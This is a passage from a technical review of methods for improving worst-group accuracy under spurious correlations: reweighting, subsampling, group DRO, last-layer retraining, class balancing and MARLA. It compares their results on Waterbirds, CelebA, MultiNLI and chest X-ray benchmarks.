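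The equivalence breaks down once a network can fit every training example. For an example that the classifier already gets right by a margin s, the logistic loss is about exp(−s). With a weight of w it becomes

w × exp(−s) = exp(−(s − ln w)),

so a weight of 19 has the same effect as subtracting 2.9 from the margin. That matters when margins are around 3. If training continues until they are around 300, it is a difference of 1%. In the limit, logistic regression reaches the same maximum-margin classifier with any positive weights.

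Discarding examples changes the solution because it changes how many examples the network has to memorize. In the earlier count of 1,000 examples, 95% of which follow the correlation, a network relying on the attribute had to memorize 50 examples, and one relying on the core feature had to memorize about 159. Subsampling keeps 25 examples per cell, or 100 in all. A network relying on the attribute still has to memorize 50, but one relying on the core feature now has to memorize about 16.

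In their 2020 paper on large models, Sagawa and colleagues tested subsampling, which kept only 3.4% of the CelebA training data and 4.6% of Waterbirds. Larger networks had lower worst-group error with subsampling but higher worst-group error with upweighting. On CelebA, a large network trained on the subsample had a worst-group error of 15.1%, compared with 25.6% for the best small network trained on all the data with weights. Their average errors were almost the same, 11.1% and 11.3%.

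Example weights still matter in ordinary fine-tuning, which stops long before the limit. Sagawa and colleagues (2019) trained networks on examples drawn equally from every cell, and tuned the penalty on large parameters and the length of training. Worst-group accuracy was 88.0% on Waterbirds and 83.3% on CelebA, far above ordinary training. On MultiNLI it was 64.8%, slightly below the 66.4% from ordinary training.

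### Group DRO

Equal weights assume that every cell is equally hard. Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) instead adjusts the weights during training. It looks for the network θ that minimizes the average loss of the worst cell:

minimize over θ: max over cells g of E[loss | g].

The algorithm keeps a weight q_g for every cell. The weights start out equal and add up to 1. Each step works as follows:

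1. Draw a cell g at random, and an example from it.
2. Multiply q_g by exp(η × loss), where η is a step size, and rescale all the weights so that they add up to 1.
3. Update the network by gradient descent on the example's loss, multiplied by q_g.

Suppose two cells have steady losses of 0.2 and 1.0, and η is 0.1. After ten draws from each, their weights are 0.31 and 0.69. In practice the harder cell's loss then falls, so its weight grows more slowly. If the loss is convex, the algorithm's error after T steps shrinks at a rate of 1/√T. This guarantee doesn't extend to neural networks. A pass through the data takes less than 5% longer than in ordinary training.

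For convex losses, some fixed set of weights gives the same solution as group DRO, but finding those weights requires solving the group DRO problem first. For other losses, such weights may not exist. Sagawa and colleagues construct an example with two data points in which group DRO has a worst loss of 0.6 and every fixed weighting has a worst loss of 1.0.

Group DRO has the same weakness as upweighting when the network can fit every training example. The worst cell's training loss is then close to zero, like every other cell's, so the algorithm has nothing left to correct. The table gives worst-group and average test accuracy for group DRO under three kinds of training.

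| Group DRO training | Waterbirds (worst / average) | CelebA (worst / average) | MultiNLI (worst / average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Until the data are fitted | 76.9% / 97.4% | 41.1% / 94.7% | 66.4% / 82.0% |
| Strong penalty on weights | 84.6% / 96.6% | 86.7% / 93.5% | No benefit |
| Few passes | 86.0% / 93.2% | 88.3% / 91.8% | 77.7% / 81.4% |

On CelebA, a network fully trained with group DRO did exactly as badly as one trained with ERM. The researchers describe the two methods as performing similarly under full training, though group DRO was 17 points ahead on Waterbirds. With the strong penalty, which was 1,000 to 10,000 times the usual one, networks lost accuracy on the rare examples under ERM and on other examples under group DRO.

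Small cells still overfit more. With the strong penalty, accuracy on the smallest Waterbirds cell was 15.4 points lower in testing than in training, compared with 1.0 point for the largest cell. The researchers therefore added C/√n_g to each cell's loss, where n_g is its number of training examples. With C = 2, this adds 0.27 for the cell with 56 images and 0.03 for the one with 3,498. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 84.6% to 90.5%, and average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. On CelebA, the gain was only about one point. Setting C to 4 overcorrected, improving the small cells at the expense of the large ones.

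These methods all rely on the few minority examples being typical of their cell. Jo, Kim and Chae (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*, trained on blond men without glasses and tested on blond men with glasses. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy on CelebA fell from 89.3% to 59.8%, while its average accuracy hardly changed. Their own method also trains against small shifts in each example's representation, with larger shifts for smaller cells. Its worst-group accuracy fell less, from 90.4% to 72.1%, but that is still a large drop for such an ordinary change.

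### Retraining only the last layer

Group DRO needs attribute labels for the whole training set. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, found that labels for a small held-out set can be enough. In their method, deep feature reweighting, they fine-tune the network with ERM, freeze every layer except the last, and replace the last layer with a new one fitted by logistic regression on held-out examples, with equal numbers from every cell. A penalty pushes the weights on unhelpful features to zero. They repeat the fit on ten random balanced subsets and average the weights.

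Retraining the last layer raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9% on Waterbirds and from 46.9% to 88.3% on CelebA. The gain on MultiNLI was smaller, from 65.9% to 74.7%. The frozen part of each network must therefore have contained much more information about the core feature than the original last layer used.

A second experiment supports this more directly. The researchers trained ResNet-50 on versions of Waterbirds with different correlations, then tested it on ordinary images and on birds cut out and placed on a gray background.

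| Training images that follow the correlation | Worst-group accuracy, ordinary images | Worst-group accuracy, gray background |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

Even a network fine-tuned without any images of waterbirds on land could recognize waterbirds once the background was removed. These networks had already learned about birds from ImageNet, so fine-tuning may have added little. But the researchers found something similar in networks without pre-training, which they trained on images that paired a simple digit with a harder picture. When 95% or 99% of the images followed the correlation, a network given a new last layer could classify the harder picture almost as well as a network trained on that picture alone. At 100%, this still worked when the harder picture was a second digit or an item of clothing, but not when it was a photograph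 of a car or truck.

This suggests that, in these benchmarks, a network that relies on a shortcut has usually learned the core feature but gives it too little weight. The exception is when the shortcut correlates perfectly with the label and the core feature is much harder to learn than the shortcut.

Last-layer retraining has limits. ImageNet classifiers tend to rely on an object's texture more than its shape. When texture and shape indicated different classes, an ordinary ResNet-50 classified by shape 21% of the time. Retraining its last layer on images without normal texture raised this to 34%, while training the whole network on those images raised it to 81%.

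### The dispute over why it works

A 2023 study found that retraining the last layer helped even when the held-out set was a random part of the training data, with the same imbalance. Better balance could not explain that improvement, so something about the two-stage procedure itself seemed to be responsible.

*On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte et al., 2025), which shares some authors with the earlier study, first tried to explain this through neural collapse, in which the representations of all training examples with the same label shrink toward a single point. Under this explanation, majority examples would dominate that point and bias the last layer. Held-out examples would not have collapsed, so a new last layer trained on them could find a fairer boundary with a large margin.

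The evidence did not support them. Representations did not collapse on any of four benchmarks, even after more than three times the usual training. The new last layer was still far from the maximum-margin solution after ten times the usual number of steps. A cell's smallest margin was also a poor predictor of its test accuracy, with correlations between −0.14 and 0.53.

They then varied the ratio of minority to majority examples from 0.05 to 1 in both stages, keeping the amount of data constant. Retraining the last layer significantly improved performance only when the held-out set was better balanced than the original training set, and reduced it when the held-out set was less balanced. On Waterbirds and the Civil Comments toxicity data, a retrained last layer performed much like a whole network trained at the same ratio. On MultiNLI, however, worst-group accuracy fell as the cells approached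 equal size.

Hill and colleagues attribute the 2023 result to how the comparison was made. On Waterbirds, the held-out images came from the benchmark's validation set, which is better balanced than its training set. On CelebA and Civil Comments, the first stage had used a form of class balancing that damages the network, so there was a lot of room to improve.

The same explanation applies to automatic feature reweighting (AFR), which retrains the last layer without attribute labels. It weights each held-out example by exp(−γp), where p is the probability the original network gave the correct label. With γ = 4, an example with p = 0.1 gets 30 times the weight of one with p = 0.95. Minority examples tend to have low p, so the weights partly balance the cells.

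None of this contradicts Kirichenko and colleagues' claim that the model has already learned the useful features and that better-balanced data leads the last layer to use them.

### Balancing the labels alone

Class balancing gives every label equal influence and ignores the attribute, so it needs no attribute annotations. It can still help, because a rare combination of label and attribute often includes a rare label. LaBonte and colleagues compared three versions: discarding examples of the common label, sampling the rare label more often, and weighting the rare label's loss more heavily.

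The last two led to the collapse described earlier, in which the network overfits the smallest cell during long training. On CelebA and Civil Comments, they ended up performing no better than no balancing, although carefully chosen early stopping seems to prevent this.

Discarding examples to balance the labels avoids this problem, but whether it helps depends on which label the small cells have. On CelebA, the smallest cell is blond men, and blond is the rarer label. Discarding images of people with other hair colors keeps all the blond men and raises their share of the data from about 0.9% to 2.9%. On Waterbirds, one of the small cells is landbirds on water, and landbird is the more common label. Balancing the labels cuts that cell from 184 images to about 56, and worst-group accuracy falls.

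The researchers' mixture method is a compromise that discards examples of the common label only until the ratio between the labels reaches, say, 3 to 1, and then draws both labels equally often. On Civil Comments, where the original ratio is 7.85 to 1, each toxic comment is then drawn 3 times as often as each harmless one, instead of nearly 8 times. The mixture did best on Waterbirds (81.1%) and Civil Comments (77.6%), while discarding examples alone did best on CelebA (74.1%).

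Choosing among these options normally requires attribute labels. On all three datasets tested, however, picking the option with the highest accuracy on its worst label led to the same choice as using attribute labels.

### When attribute labels are wrong

Even a small share of wrong attribute labels can undo most of the balancing. Stromberg and colleagues derive a formula for the true share of minority-cell examples in a dataset that was balanced using attribute labels, some of them flipped at random. The table applies this formula to data in which 96% of examples follow the correlation.

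| Attribute labels that are wrong | True minority share after balancing |
|---|---|
| 0% | 50% |
| 1% | 40% |
| 5% | 22% |
| 10% | 14% |
| 50% | 4% |

This happens because majority examples are so common. With 5% of labels wrong, 4.8% of the data are majority examples that look like minority ones, and only 3.8% are minority examples with the right label. A weaker correlation makes the problem much milder. If 80% of examples follow the correlation, the same error rate leaves a true minority share of 42%.

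In their model, the worst-group accuracy of both upweighting and subsampling falls steadily as the noise increases, and reaches the ERM level when half the attribute labels are wrong. They propose guessing which examples are in the minority instead. A heavily penalized linear classifier trained on the frozen representations should learn mainly the spurious feature, so the examples it gets wrong probably belong to the minority cells. Upweighting these examples outperformed the methods that rely on attribute labels on several datasets once 5% of those labels were wrong.

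In *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation*, Alloula and colleagues found group DRO and resampling more tolerant of wrong cell labels. Both methods lost performance when more than 10% of the labels were wrong, but still beat ERM. The correlation was weaker, at 87.5%. The data also had four cells, so a label that was wrong half the time still carried some information.

### When the subgroups are the wrong ones

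Accurate labels for an irrelevant attribute do not help either, as the study's earlier results showed. To explain why, Alloula and colleagues calculated how close each way of grouping the data can bring the training set to one with no correlations. They measured this with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical.

| Groups used in training | Smallest divergence | Accuracy, worse-off subgroup | Accuracy gap |
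|---|---|---|---|
| None (ERM) | 0.527 | 70.5% | 6.4 points |
| Random groups | 0.527 | 69.3% | 7.5 points |
| Second attribute and label | 0.527 | 69.9% | 7.4 points |
| First attribute and label | 0.113 | 77.9% | 3.2 points |
| Both attributes and label | 0 | 79.2% | 2.0 points |

The first attribute is correlated with the label, and the performance gap is between subgroups of the second. Balancing groups defined by the first attribute and the label removes the main correlation but leaves a smaller problem. Four fifths of the minority examples come from one subgroup of the second attribute, so balancing makes that subgroup too common among them. Divergence and performance correlated with a strength of 0.73 to 0.97 across the four datasets and two methods. Calculating divergence requires knowing every relevant attribute, which is rarely possible outside an experiment.

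Dividing correct groups more finely did no harm, so it is safer to use too many groups than too few.

This may also explain why balancing the training data by sex did not remove the sex gaps in chest X-ray classification. Alloula and colleagues describe later work by Olesen and colleagues, who found that chest drains and ECG wires appeared at different rates in men's and women's images, and that the network used them to predict disease. When the test data were balanced for drains and wires, the network performed equally well for both sexes.

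### When there are no attribute labels at all

Many methods described as needing no attribute labels still use them for tuning. Just Train Twice (JTT) trains one network, then trains a second with extra copies of the examples the first got wrong. Its worst-group accuracy on CelebA is 81.1% when tuned with attribute labels. In *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*, Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026) tuned JTT without those labels and got 48.3%, below the 57.6% they measured for ERM.

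Such methods can also lower worst-group accuracy when ERM already performs well. On a registry of patients with acute coronary syndrome, ERM had a worst-group accuracy of 93.3%, while JTT and AFR, tuned without attribute labels, had 67.2% and 52.7%.

Knowing only some of the groups is risky because group DRO's objective does nothing to protect a group missing from its list. The researchers prove that there is always at least one group whose omission has one of two results: either ERM already does as well as group DRO on the remaining groups, or some group DRO solution does worse than ERM on the omitted group.

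### Low-rank corrections

Their own method, MARLA, changes the last layer in only a few directions. It works in three steps:

1. Run the fine-tuned network on held-out examples, and give more weight to those where the correct label gets a low probability.
2. Find the k directions in which the weighted representations vary most.
3. Learn a correction to the network's scores that uses only those k directions.

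With two labels and k = 10, the correction has 20 trainable parameters, while a new last layer on ResNet-50's 2,048-dimensional representation has about 4,100.

With no attribute labels for training or tuning, MARLA reached a worst-group accuracy of 90.1% on Waterbirds and 82.8% on CelebA. MARLA restricts which directions its correction can use. Without that restriction, worst-group accuracy fell to 82.0% on Waterbirds, and from 75.3% to 56.4% on CheXpert. The restriction probably helps because a few hundred difficult examples are too little data for adjusting thousands of weights.

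In an artificial test, the method worked only when k was at least as large as the number of distinct ways the network failed. Choosing the directions without the weights did not help at any k. The method also assumes that low confidence identifies the right examples, which can be false when labels are wrong.

Like LoRA, MARLA makes a low-rank change, but only to the last layer, so these results don't show whether LoRA inside a network produces larger or smaller gaps than full fine-tuning. The closest evidence is the CheXagent experiment, in which LoRA and last-layer training responded similarly to changes in allocation.

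### The methods side by side

The table gives worst-group accuracy on three benchmarks. It also gives each method's change in average accuracy relative to ERM, in percentage points and in the same order as the benchmarks.

| Method | Attribute labels needed | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | Change in average accuracy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | None | 74.9% | 46.9% | 65.9% | – | Kirichenko and colleagues |
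| Upweighting cells | Training set, tuning | 88.0% | 83.3% | 64.8% | −1.9, −2.0, −1.6 | Sagawa and colleagues |
| Subsampling cells | Training set, tuning | 89.1% | 85.6% | 68.9% | Not reported | Kirichenko and colleagues |
| Group DRO | Training set, tuning | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% | −3.5, −2.0, −1.4 | Sagawa and colleagues |
| Last layer, balanced held-out set | Held-out set | 92.9% | 88.3% | 74.7% | −3.9, −4.0, −0.7 | Kirichenko and colleagues |
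| JTT | Tuning | 86.7% | 81.1% | 72.6% | −4.8, −7.3, −4.2 | Kirichenko and colleagues |
| JTT | None | 71.2% | 48.3% | 65.1% | +4.8, +0.9, +0.4 | Gourabathina and colleagues |
| Class balancing, best version | None | 81.1% | 74.1% | Already balanced | Not reported | LaBonte and colleagues |
| MARLA | None | 90.1% | 82.8% | 69.7% | +9.6, +0.2, +0.2 | Gourabathina and colleagues |

Differences of a few points between studies mean little because their ERM baselines and tuning differ. The class-balancing study also used a newer image network, ConvNeXt-V2. MARLA's 9.6-point gain on Waterbirds looks like an artifact. ERM's average accuracy in that study was 84.1%, versus 97% to 98% in the others, probably because the researchers did not weight the test cells by their shares of the training data.

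Two patterns are clearer. Retraining the last layer on a small held-out set with group labels does about as well as running group DRO with group labels on all the training data, except on MultiNLI. MultiNLI is also the hardest of the three datasets to improve on, and only group DRO gains more than ten points there.

### Does the worse-off group rise or the better-off group fall?

Usually accuracy rises in the worst cell and falls in the better-off ones, but the rise is much larger. Making a better-off cell worse doesn't improve the group DRO objective, which counts only the highest loss. It can reduce a penalty on the difference between subgroups, as when the penalized CelebA network equalized its errors by missing most blond people of both sexes.

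Retraining the last layer still adds errors in the better-off cells, which are large. In 10,000 photographs with the same mix as CelebA's training set, about 85 would be of blond men. If blond men are the worst cell before and after retraining, the retrained model classifies about 35 more of them correctly. Average accuracy falls by four points, or 400 photographs, so the other cells must gain about 435 errors, roughly 12 for each one corrected among blond men. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how common each cell will be in use and how much harm each error does.

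Balancing can raise accuracy in both subgroups if the correlation is absent when the classifier is used. Alloula and colleagues tested on data without the correlation and found that balancing by the first attribute and the label also raised accuracy in the better-performing subgroup, from 76.9% to 81.1%.

The trade-off between worst-group and average accuracy was least favorable on chest X-rays. On CheXpert, MARLA raised worst-group accuracy from 41.7% to 75.3% but lowered average accuracy from 88.6% to 79.6%. Retraining the last layer with balanced labels, without trying to identify disadvantaged examples, gave almost the same worst-group accuracy (74.6%) and average accuracy (79.3%). Much of the change therefore probably came from predicting the rarer label more often, which finds more patients who have the condition but also raises more false alarms.
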